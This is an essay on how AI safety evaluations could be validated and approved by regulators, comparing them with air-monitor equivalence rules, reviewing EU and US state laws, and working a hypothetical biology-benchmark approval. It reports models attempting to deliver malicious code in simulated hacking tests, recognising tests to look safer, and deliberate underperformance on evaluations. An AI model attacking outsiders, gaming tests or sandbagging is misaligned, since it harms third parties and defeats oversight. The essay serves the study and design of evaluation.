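A monitor whose readings matched the filter's last year will usually match them this year, unless the instrument or the mix of particles changes. AI evaluations have another source of disagreement, because models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Two tests that give matching results on today's models may therefore give different results on the next generation, even if neither test changes.

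Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which gave the model an opportunity to attack outsiders. The researchers recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to them and, when it held back, the main reason in its written reasoning:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
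| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack if attacking were easier. A test that only counted attacks would treat the two models as equally safe.

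Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about how much of it comes from training and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic trained the models and has an interest in crediting the training, but the institute's data do not rule out that explanation, since a model can suspect a test and also be better behaved.

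Recognition can make a model look too safe if it holds back because it suspects its behaviour is being tested, or too dangerous if it attacks because it believes the whole environment is fake and nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models also state that they are in a simulation during real use, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident.

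A simple formula shows how recognition can break an agreement between two tests:

measured rate = (1 − *r*) × rate when unaware + *r* × rate when aware

Suppose a model attacks in 30 percent of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. An older version recognises neither of two tests, so both measure an attack rate of 30 percent. A newer version with the same tendencies recognises the first test in 10 percent of runs and the second in 70 percent, so the measured rates fall to 27 percent and 9 percent. A regulator who had approved the second test because it agreed with the first on the older version would wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen by 70 percent.

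If the newer version recognised both tests in 70 percent of runs, both would give the same wrong result of 9 percent. A side-by-side comparison can't detect an error that both tests share, just as it can't detect a calibration error shared by two ozone monitors.

Evaluators could try to correct for recognition by measuring *r*, but they have no reliable way to measure it. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible behaviour test in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a behaviour test 45 percent of the time. The question may have given it the idea, or it may have suspected a test during the exercise without writing that down.

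## What current AI law says about evaluation methods

Two tests of the same model can give opposite results, so it matters which one a regulator will accept. The EU and three US states have passed laws that call for evaluations or audits of AI models, and members of Congress have proposed more. None of the enacted laws names an official test for a dangerous capability or lets a regulator declare another test equivalent to it, the way Part 53 lets the EPA do for air monitors. They leave the choice of test to the developer or the evaluator.

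### Approving evaluators and approving methods

A government can approve the organisation that runs a test, the test itself, or both. The EPA approves a method when it designates an air monitor, because the designation covers an instrument with particular settings, whoever operates it. Several US laws and bills instead provide for a government to approve organisations, by recognising outside bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) as competent to assess AI systems.

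Neither kind of approval can replace the other. Experienced state agencies got readings that were too high from the T640 because the instrument was at fault, and an agency that handles its filters carelessly will get readings that are too low even with the reference method. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Applying an evaluation method correctly does not establish that the method can support the conclusion.

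The enacted laws differ in who chooses the method and who judges the result:

| Law | Who chooses the method | What they must show | Who judges it | Can approval be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | That its evaluations are state of the art | European Commission | There is no approval of methods, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 813 | Evaluator | Expertise and independence | Government Operations Agency | Yes, mainly for misconduct or incompetence |
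| Connecticut pilot | Evaluator | A measurable target and a test protocol for each risk | Department of Consumer Protection | Yes, including for deficient methods |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | That it complied with the law and its own safety framework | An auditor it hires | There is no approval to withdraw |

### Alternative means of compliance in the EU

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. According to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the article does not list any protocols.

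A developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or by meeting a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission has requested for use with EU law. A developer that does neither must, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

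This is the closest EU provision to an application for equivalence, since the developer makes a proposal and a public authority decides. But the article does not define "adequate" or require a comparison with another method. It also concerns one developer's compliance, so if the Commission accepted an unusual test from one company, the article would not entitle a second company to use it. By contrast, any state can use a monitor that the EPA has designated.

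Most large developers have taken the first route. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice. They can choose methods that suit the model and the risk, such as question sets, uplift trials and model organisms. They must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

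The chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is correct for the conditions of the test), external validity (it also holds outside them) and reproducibility. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities and reduce the risk that it deceives them by deliberately doing badly. The chapter sets no numerical limits like the EPA's limits on a monitor's slope and intercept, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a test was good enough.

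Developers report their results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how they ran and scored each evaluation, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Five can illustrate a test but are too few to check it. If a grader misjudged 10 percent of the transcripts, five random ones would include no errors 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

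### Equal or better outcomes

One passage of the Code, recital (f), directly addresses alternatives. It covers developers that can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are also more efficient. Signatories agree that such innovations advance the state of the art and deserve consideration for wider adoption. However, a recital explains the purpose of a text and is weaker than a commitment. Recital (f) also provides no procedure for demonstrating an equal outcome and does not specify who decides.

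Recital (a) lets a developer use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a simple test might be enough to clear a model as weak as GPT-2 but could not clear a model near the danger threshold.

The Code is more definite about security. It lists measures for protecting a model from theft, and a signatory that departs from one must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it to the AI Office. This rule works because the Code states the objectives, such as preventing unauthorised access to a network. A similar rule for evaluations would need an objective for each test, such as detecting a given amount of help with a biological attack, but the Code does not provide these objectives.

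The Code also uses the term "safe reference model", but for comparing models rather than methods. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and there is no other reason to expect materially more risk. The new model is then exempt from outside evaluation. The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment, unless it was already on the market when the Code came out.

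Equal benchmark scores can hide a real difference between models. If two models each answer about half of 200 questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, the 95 percent margin on the difference between their scores is about 10 percentage points either way. The Code calls for developers to allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors but doesn't specify its size. A larger benchmark would reduce the random error, but it could still miss differences in behaviour. Mythos 5 usually gave reassuring answers to direct questions about an attack that it then carried out in simulation.

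Under the Code, if a model loses its reference status, for example because it turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference for any model that relied on it, or to complete the parts of the assessment that the developer had skipped. This is more lenient than section 53.16, under which the EPA cancels every equivalent designation when it replaces a reference method.

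### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small would probably have to rely heavily on developers' own evidence.

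According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of enforcement. The Commission does not appear to have ruled yet on whether an alternative evaluation method is adequate.

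The Commission may not have had many occasions to assess alternative means of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must use alternative means for transparency and copyright but not for evaluation. Meta is not on the list. The Commission also tells companies that signing brings more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways, which discourages them from trying alternatives.

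Harmonised standards are not yet a practical option either. The Act requires "standardised protocols" for evaluating the most capable models, but Europe has not yet standardised them. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a 2025 analysis by interface, explains that standards can take years to write and that the Code fills the gap until they exist. The lack of standards also affects the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and the European Commission cited it when proposing changes to the Act in 2025. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

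### California's evaluator designation

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for designating IVOs. Applicants will have to submit "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify the methods behind its assessment, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

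This is approval of an evaluator. The agency will see the proposed methods, but the law does not require the applicant to show that they give correct results. Kalkar and colleagues quote the law as requiring "documented methods", but that phrase does not appear in the enacted text. Even if it did, documenting a method does not show that it is accurate. The EPA thoroughly documented the Jacobs-Hochheiser method when it had no data on the method's accuracy.

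Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. In one version collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. In another, described in an analysis by the California Assembly, a state commission would have published standards and procedures for assessing AI systems, which would have come closer to approving methods. The final law keeps the designation of evaluators and requires the agency to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria.

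The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, false statements, poor cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence. These grounds might not cover an IVO that carefully and honestly used a method later found to be wrong.

Outsiders may have trouble finding such an error because IVOs can redact trade secrets from the annual summary of methods they must send to the agency and the legislature, as long as they describe and justify the redaction. Georgia found the EPA's mistakes in the T640 correction only once the formula was public. An IVO has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could still publish evidence of how well its method works.

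SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois requires audits of the largest AI developers but has no system for approving auditors. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law "describes a profession that does not exist".

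The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The second requirement is hard to meet because, as Malackowski and Malackowski point out, the field has not yet agreed on such standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice.

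The audit also checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not how dangerous its model is. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, and compliance includes following that framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise describes the audit as covering compliance and internal controls. If a framework says the company will measure biological risk with a written quiz, the company could pass the audit by giving the quiz properly and acting on the score, even if the quiz is a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

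The law does not approve evaluators or evaluation methods, but it requires the auditor's report to describe the audit's methodology. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Other researchers could then criticise weak audits, if the redacted copy contains enough detail.

SB 315 has an equivalence procedure for legal requirements, not for evaluation methods. The state emergency management agency can designate federal rules or guidance whose audit and incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer can then comply with the federal version instead, and the agency must update its guidance if the federal version stops qualifying. Officials can compare two sets of requirements by reading them, but to compare two evaluations they would need test results from the same models.

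### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut comes closest to approving methods. Section 47 of Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031, with no more than five IVOs. For each risk it intends to cover, an applicant must propose:

- a definition of the acceptable level of risk
- measurable indicators and target levels for them, with the data behind the targets
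- a protocol for checking whether AI models continue to meet the targets

The Department of Consumer Protection approves an evaluator (IVO) together with its methods. It can withdraw approval if the verification process is "ineffective or misleading", or if a verified model has caused the kind of harm the IVO meant to prevent and that harm reflects a serious deficiency in the IVO's methods. The first ground matters more for catastrophic risks because the department can act on it before harm occurs. An IVO must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data.

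Under Connecticut's Act, applicants propose the acceptable level of risk, and the department only decides whether to approve them. Two IVOs could set different levels for the same danger, and the Act does not require anyone to compare them on the same models. Kalkar and colleagues nevertheless list Connecticut's risk standards as set by the state. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, similarly quotes the law professor Gillian Hadfield's summary of the idea: "government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify whether those outcomes are met".

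A developer could take advantage of such differences because nothing in Section 47 stops it from trying another IVO after failing with one. If five IVOs each had a 30 percent chance of passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes were unrelated, a developer that applied to all five would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁵). The chance would be lower if the IVOs tended to make the same mistakes, but letting each design its own method makes that less likely.

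A developer that passes can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but only for risks that the IVO's approval covers. It cannot use the verification against the state. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, about 15 months after the pilot begins, so there may be little evidence by then of whether verified models are safer.

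### Federal proposals and voluntary testing

Both main federal proposals would license evaluators, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The *FRONTIER AI Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. It would also ask the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. If IVOs had to use them, CAISI would in effect be approving methods too. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first.

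The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, would have CAISI license IVOs to audit the most advanced models twice a year. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade more organisations to become IVOs, but it would also cover an IVO that carelessly relied on a bad method. CAISI would therefore need to check methods itself.

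Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people. Evaluation methods would find this standard hard to meet, because there is little evidence linking test scores to amounts of harm. Regulators might be unable to act on a worrying result because nobody had validated the test.

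Without a federal law, testing depends on what developers agree to. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Such access helps evaluators run a test properly, but it does not make the test valid. Kalkar and colleagues criticise a "voluntary accord", endorsed by leading companies and the Trump administration, for letting the companies choose and pay their evaluators. They compare this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

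### How much proof to require

Kalkar and colleagues argue that wide use and professional acceptance are not enough to make a method credible, and that its credibility should rest on evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limitations. They point to forensic science, where reviewers examine the scientific basis of a technique, and to drug testing, where the FDA asks for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose.

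The nuclear example is closer to AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has guidance on validating the computer models that predict how a reactor would behave in an accident, including by comparing predictions with experimental data. Nobody would cause a reactor accident to test such a model, so the evidence has to be indirect, as it is for the worst AI risks. But nuclear engineers understand the physics that connects an experiment to a real reactor much better than AI researchers understand how a planted behaviour relates to a natural one.

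In their proposal, research bodies would run validation studies and share test materials, and IVOs would justify their choice of method for each assessment. A separate oversight body would judge the justification. Where no reliable method exists, the IVO would have to disclose this, and it could report that the evidence was insufficient. Without that option, an evaluator might give a confident "pass" or "fail" that the method doesn't support. Their discussion of validity does not set any error limits, so the oversight body would still have to decide how much error to accept.

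BSA, a trade group for software companies, opposed SB 813 as premature, arguing that AI auditing is still developing and that suitable methods depend on the system, the risk and the setting. Its members may have commercial reasons to resist audits, but there are other reasons to keep methods flexible. Developers could game a fixed official test, and if approval took as long as it did for the FPM-377C, an AI test could be out of date by the time it was approved.

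These are good arguments against making everyone use one test, but they don't justify accepting a test without evidence. A regulator could be as open to different techniques as the EPA is under Method 301 and still ask each evaluator to show what its method detects and how often it raises false alarms.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest introducing such requirements in stages. At first, an oversight body would check what it can already verify, such as an evaluator's expertise and quality control, and would approve each evaluator only for particular kinds of work. The body would then require validated methods as they became available. The first stage could become permanent, because organisations approved on their credentials would have little reason to welcome a harder test. California could avoid this without a new law, since SB 813 already requires the agency to review its criteria regularly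 and revise them as technology and best practices change.

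## An approval procedure for an alternative AI evaluation, worked through

Suppose a developer asks a regulator to let it use an automated biology benchmark instead of an uplift trial when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. No current law provides for such an application. The developer, regulator and test data in this example are hypothetical, but AI companies already decide whether their models need stronger safeguards.

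When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against helping people make biological and other weapons. The company said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic as calling the step "precautionary and provisional". In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as one reason for the company's strong biological safeguards.

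Human uplift trials are rare and small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven developers, of which only Anthropic had reported a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A cheap substitute could let many more developers check their models, if its results were accurate.

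### The claim and the permitted use

The application must name the trial the benchmark would replace. In this example, 40 people use the model with its safeguards removed and another 40 use only the internet. Each person writes a plan for a harmless stand-in project, and graders score the plans out of 100 without knowing who used the model.

uplift = average mark with AI − average mark without AI

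The regulator has already decided that a model with an uplift of 20 points or more needs stronger safeguards. The developer claims that its benchmark can predict the uplift from the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, using a formula it fitted to earlier models:

predicted uplift = 0.6 × (benchmark score − 30)

The application must also state what the benchmark may be used for. In this example, it may be used only to decide whether a model gives novices enough help with biology to need stronger safeguards. Approval would not cover help to trained biologists or any public claim that the model is safe, because the trial tests neither.

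### Four substitutes for a reference

A regulator can declare one trial official, as the EPA did with its first nitrogen dioxide method. The applicant can then show whether the benchmark leads to the same decisions as that trial, but not whether the trial itself tracks the danger.

The choice of trial could decide the outcome. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices who solved biology problems on a computer with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from about the same period, estimated an improvement of only about 1.4 times on a typical task, with wide uncertainty. If the rule required stronger safeguards when AI doubled novices' performance, the computer-based study would trigger it and the laboratory trial would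 be inconclusive. The regulator would therefore have to decide whether the rule should depend on correct answers, as counted in the first study, or on completed laboratory tasks, as counted in the second.

Known-content samples don't require an official trial. Evaluators could train a model further on virology and check that its benchmark score rises, or tell a capable model to do badly and see whether the testers notice. These checks can show that the benchmark responds to biological knowledge and that the procedure catches some kinds of cheating, but not how much a novice gains from the knowledge.

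Agreement among several methods is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three methods each miss 20 percent of dangerous models. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.8 percent of dangerous models will get past all three. But if 10 percent of dangerous models recognise every test and hide their ability, at least 10 percent will get past all three, even though each method still misses only 20 percent.

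The fourth option is to approve the benchmark for screening only. A low enough score would clear a model, and any other score would send it to the full trial. The applicant would still need evidence from one of the other three options that low scores are trustworthy, but wouldn't have to show that a high score means danger, because the full trial would determine whether the model is dangerous.

### Setting limits from the cost of mistakes

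A false alarm makes a developer add safeguards that its model does not need. They may block legitimate biologists, but the developer can remove them later. A missed danger puts a model without those safeguards in the hands of people who might use it to cause an outbreak, and nobody can undo that. The regulator can turn this difference into a rule:

break-even probability = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

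If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, stronger safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5 percent. Without other evidence about a model, the regulator therefore sets the cut-off score so that a model exactly on the danger line has at most a 5 percent chance of scoring below the cut-off. The regulator also allows at most a 20 percent chance of a false alarm for a model with no uplift, since a test that flagged nearly every model would be useless.

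These two error rates determine how much bias is acceptable. Suppose the benchmark's predictions have a random scatter of 4 points and a bias of up to *B* points in either direction. The cut-off then has to satisfy two conditions:

highest safe cut-off = 20 − 1.645 × 4 − *B* = 13.4 − *B*

lowest useful cut-off = 0 + 0.842 × 4 + *B* = 3.4 + *B*

The two meet when *B* is 5 points, which puts the cut-off at a predicted uplift of 8.4. A benchmark with more than 5 points of bias can't satisfy both conditions. If the scatter were 8 points instead of 4, the largest allowable bias would be close to zero.

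The cost ratio of 19 is the weakest part of this calculation, because nobody knows how much harm a missed danger would do. But any cut-off implies some ratio, and stating the ratio lets people argue about it.

### An equivalence test on twelve models

The regulator chooses three versions of a model from each of four developers and arranges a trial of each one, which takes 960 participants in all. It then compares the results with the benchmark's predictions:

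| Model | Uplift in trial | Predicted uplift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| A2 | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| A3 | 23 | 30 | +7 |
| B1 | 9 | 1 | −8 |
| B2 | 18 | 7 | −11 |
| B3 | 27 | 22 | −5 |
| C1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C2 | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| C3 | 21 | 16 | −5 |
| D1 | 6 | −2 | −8 |
| D2 | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| D3 | 24 | 29 | +5 |

The average difference is −1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 6.0. Under an ordinary significance test, the benchmark would pass if it showed no statistically significant bias, which makes it easier to pass with less data. With only four models and the same scatter, even a bias of 9 points would not be statistically significant.

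An equivalence test puts the burden on the applicant, who has to show that the bias is smaller than the 5-point limit. It consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. The standard error is 6.0 ÷ √12, or 1.74 points:

t for reading too low = (−1.5 + 5) ÷ 1.74 = 2.0

t for reading too high = (5 − (−1.5)) ÷ 1.74 = 3.7

The benchmark passes because both figures exceed 1.796, the critical value for 12 models. Equivalently, the 90 percent confidence interval for its bias, −4.6 to +1.6, is within the limits. The test is demanding, since an unbiased benchmark with the same scatter would fail roughly three times in ten.

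Much of the scatter comes from the trials. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with 40 people per group has a standard error of 4.5 points. Removing this leaves about 4 points for the benchmark itself:

√(6.0² − 4.5²) = 4.0

Trials with 10 people per group, like Anthropic's, would raise the standard deviation of the differences to 9.8 points. The confidence interval would then extend 5.1 points on either side of the average, and the benchmark would fail even if its average error were zero.

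### Too few independent models

The calculation treats the 12 models as independent, but three versions from one developer probably share much of their training. On average, the benchmark's scores are 5 points too high for developer A's models, 8 too low for B's, 1 too low for C's and 2 too low for D's. When the regulator repeats the test with these four averages in place of the 12 differences, the confidence interval runs from −7.8 to +4.8, and the benchmark fails.

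Testing more versions from the same developers would help little. Results vary so much between developers that the regulator would need about nine developers to bring the interval inside the limits, and the Future of Life Institute's list has seven. There may never be enough developers of the most capable models.

A low reading for developer B is the dangerous kind of error, because it makes B's models look less helpful than they are. The estimate of B's bias comes from three noisy trials, so the true bias could be as large as −13. A model from B with an uplift of 20 would then have a predicted uplift of 7 and would not trigger the safeguards.

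Even without this problem, a prediction for a single new model is very uncertain. If the predicted uplift is 10 points, the 95 percent interval for the model's trial result runs from about −2 to 25, so the model could be useless to a novice or well over the danger line. The benchmark's own scatter is also poorly known, and could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. If the scatter is 4 points, a model on the danger line has less than a 1 percent chance of scoring below the 8.4 cut-off, given the average bias of −1.5, but if it is 9 points, the chance is about 14 percent.

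### Approval for screening only

The regulator refuses to let the benchmark replace the trial but approves it for screening. A false alarm now leads only to a trial, so the regulator can afford more of them. It therefore lowers the permitted chance of missing a model on the danger line from 5 to 1 percent, and allows for the worst bias in the developer-level interval:

screening cut-off = 20 − 7.8 − 2.33 × 4 = 2.9

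A model does not need a trial if its predicted uplift is below 2.9 points, which corresponds to a benchmark score of about 35 percent. This rule would clear three of the 12 models (B1, C1 and D1), whose trial results were 9, 2 and 6. The old cut-off of 8.4 would also have cleared B2, whose trial result of 18 is uncomfortably close to the danger line. If the true scatter is 9 points, the new cut-off still limits the chance of a miss to about 4 percent.

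There is some evidence that testing the model alone errs on the safe side. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, because the novices did not draw out the models' full abilities. A benchmark would then overstate what novices can do with a model and cause unnecessary trials. But it could miss kinds of help that its questions don't measure, such as saving time. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

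If the screen lets one model in four skip a trial, 48 later models must be screened just to make up for the 12 trials that went into the evidence. The scheme makes more sense if developers are already running trials and the regulator can collect the results.

The screen will also clear fewer models as AI improves. None of the newest versions in the table comes close to passing it, and Anthropic's own evaluations had reached a similar point by Claude Opus 4.

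### Conditions on the approval

One objection is that the applicant produces its own evidence. The EPA accepts this for air monitors, but few outsiders could afford to repeat 12 human trials to check the results. In this example, the regulator therefore chooses the models and hires the organisation that runs the trials. The developer runs only the benchmark and must hand over the answers and marks for each question. Even small errors can matter. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, for example, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

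Developers could also train a model to score low on the approved test while leaving it just as useful to a novice. The regulator can check for this by keeping some questions secret. If a model gets 34 percent of 200 official questions right but 50 percent of 200 secret ones of the same difficulty, the 16-point gap is well beyond the margin of error of about 10 points. The model would then need a trial because of its score on the secret questions, even though it passed the screen on the official ones.

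Refusals can produce the same misleading result. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on a virology task, they scored a refusal as zero. This scoring is reasonable for measuring what a released model does, but it makes a capable model with strict safeguards look incapable. The approval therefore requires developers to test a version without those safeguards. Testers must also give the model the tools and prompts that a determined user would have, and check for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

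Applying stronger safeguards to a model helps only if they work. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of one chemical and biological risk after disclosing that its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Approving the benchmark would not show whether the safeguards work, so the regulator would need to check them separately.

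### Expiry, changes and withdrawal

The approval expires after a year, and renewal requires new trials of at least one recent model from each developer. This guards against locking in a test that suited older models. According to the same blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated: models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. A saturated screening test would be useless but fairly safe, since every model would go to a trial. It would be much more dangerous if new models recognised the test and deliberately failed it, because the test would then clear them.

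An expiry date doesn't fully prevent lock-in, because a company that sells the approved benchmark will lobby to keep it. The regulator can reduce this problem by approving any other method that meets the same limits and publishing the trial results so that rivals can test their methods against them.

Any change to the questions, the automatic grader or the standard prompts needs approval before use. The developer reruns the new version on the 12 stored models and compares the results with those of the original trial, which requires no new participants. Comparing them only with the previous version's results would let small errors add up. For example, five changes that each lowered the predictions by 1 point would use up the whole 5-point allowance.

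To find errors after approval, the regulator picks a few cleared models at random each year and puts them through the full trial. If a trial shows an uplift above 20 points, the regulator suspends the screen's approval at once. It then repeats the trial before deciding whether to withdraw the approval, because a model with a true uplift of 15 points would give such a result about 13 percent of the time from noise alone. During the suspension, developers that relied on the screen must either add the stronger safeguards or run their own trials. If the second trial confirms the result, the regulator withdraws the approval.

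Suspending first is harsher on the applicant than the EPA's procedure, but a wrongful suspension does far less harm than a missed danger. The rules also set a deadline for the regulator to respond to evidence of an error from anyone, to avoid a delay like the one over the T640.

### Does approval lend the test too much authority?

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to treating AI evaluations as technical standards. Standards are supposed to earn their legitimacy through expertise in the relevant field and a process that seeks consensus among the people they affect. AI evaluations often come from the companies that sell the models, without such a process. Describing them in the language of standards gives them "unearned authority and legitimacy" and makes political choices about acceptable harm look like technical ones.

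Abdu and Jacobs don't think making evaluations more like standards would solve this, because it would make them seem even more authoritative. They want agreed standards to come first. In other industries, an evaluation checks whether a product meets a standard that people have already debated, but in AI the evaluation often takes the standard's place.

In the example, the 20-point danger line is the standard, and the benchmark is only a way to check whether a model crosses it. The objection is decisive if the developer proposes both the line and the test, as Connecticut's pilot would allow an evaluator to do. It is weaker if the regulator sets the line first, after hearing from biologists, public health officials and the public. The regulator should set the cost ratio the same way, because it determines how many dangerous models may pass.

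Abdu and Jacobs's essay also contains an argument for approval. They point out that with so many evaluations and so little agreement about them, companies can choose the ones that suit them. A rule that specifies the test, the cut-off and the permitted use in advance takes away much of that choice.

Still, people may take "government-approved" to mean more than the evidence supports. The regulator could call the benchmark "approved for screening" instead of "equivalent", publish the benchmark's estimated miss rate with every approval, and forbid developers from advertising a cleared score. These steps would not address the wider worry that officials will concentrate on dangers that happen to have an approved test.

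### Reviewing the whole safety argument

The main alternative is to have experts judge a developer's complete case that its model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such a case. Its section on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, rests on eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

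A review of this sort can weigh evidence that no single test covers. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their reasons are much more useful than a pass, a fail or a benchmark score, because they show that the conclusion could stop being true as models become more capable.

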